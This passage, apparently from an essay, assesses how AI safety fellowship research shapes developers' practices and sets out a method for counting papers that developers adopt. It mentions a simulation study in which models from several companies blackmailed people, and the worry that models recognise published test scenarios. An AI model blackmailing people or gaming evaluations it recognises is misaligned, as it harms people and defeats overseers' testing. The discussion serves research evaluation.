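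The fellows' direct influence depends on what Anthropic would have done with its own assessment alone. It might have built a similar test a few months later, in which case the project saved that time. Or it might have treated blackmail as an odd result in one model family and worked on something else. The project made that mistake less likely by showing that other companies' models behaved the same way, so the cause wasn't peculiar to Claude.

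The best evidence of direct influence here would be how other developers responded. If any of them changed its training because it read that its models had blackmailed people in a simulation, the research influenced a company that had not supervised it. Asking whether Anthropic used the research before it hired the fellows is not much help, because they worked in Anthropic's own program and the company knew their results from the beginning.

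Publishing the test also had a drawback. Later models may learn about the blackmail scenario from their training data and recognize it, which makes a good result less convincing. Kutasov and colleagues deliberately used models whose main training had finished before the scenario became public. A developer that adopts a published test may need to keep writing new versions, which is some of the work that the paper seems to have saved its staff.

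### From chosen cases to a count

Inoculation prompting and agentic misalignment are well-known cases because Anthropic wrote about using them. They show that fellowship research can have direct influence, but not how common that is. A program with 200 papers could list the same five impressive examples on its website whether nobody had used the other 195 or developers had used 60 of them without telling anyone.

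To estimate how common direct influence is, a researcher would have to start from a complete list of a program's papers, not just its successes. She could then search every frontier developer's system cards, risk reports and safety publications for each paper. She would need to look for the method as well as the title, since *Shallow Beliefs* shows how easily credit can shift to a later paper.

For each match, she would record whether the developer only mentioned the work, used it to test a model, or used it in training or safeguards. She would also record the date and whether an author or mentor worked for the developer at the time. If 20 papers appeared in system cards and 18 had a mentor at the company that issued the card, fellowship research would look useful, but mainly to the organizations that had supervised it. If half had no such connection, publication itself would seem to account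 for much more of the research's influence.

She would also need to know how often developers use other papers. Suppose they use 5% of a program's papers and 5% of similar papers by researchers who were never fellows. The program may still produce useful research, but developers are no more likely to use its papers than similar ones from elsewhere. The comparison papers should cover the same topics and come from the same months, because developers are more likely to use a new paper on cheating in coding tasks than an old one on a topic they have dropped.

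A modest search would give only a rough answer. If developers had used 5 papers out of a random sample of 100, the true share could be from about 2% to 11%. The count would also be a minimum, because companies don't disclose everything they use. Programs could improve the count by asking mentors, a year after each project ends, whether anyone at their organization has used the results and whether they would have done the same work without the fellow. Mentors may overrate projects they supervised, but they know about uses that never appear in a system card, and they can also report failures.
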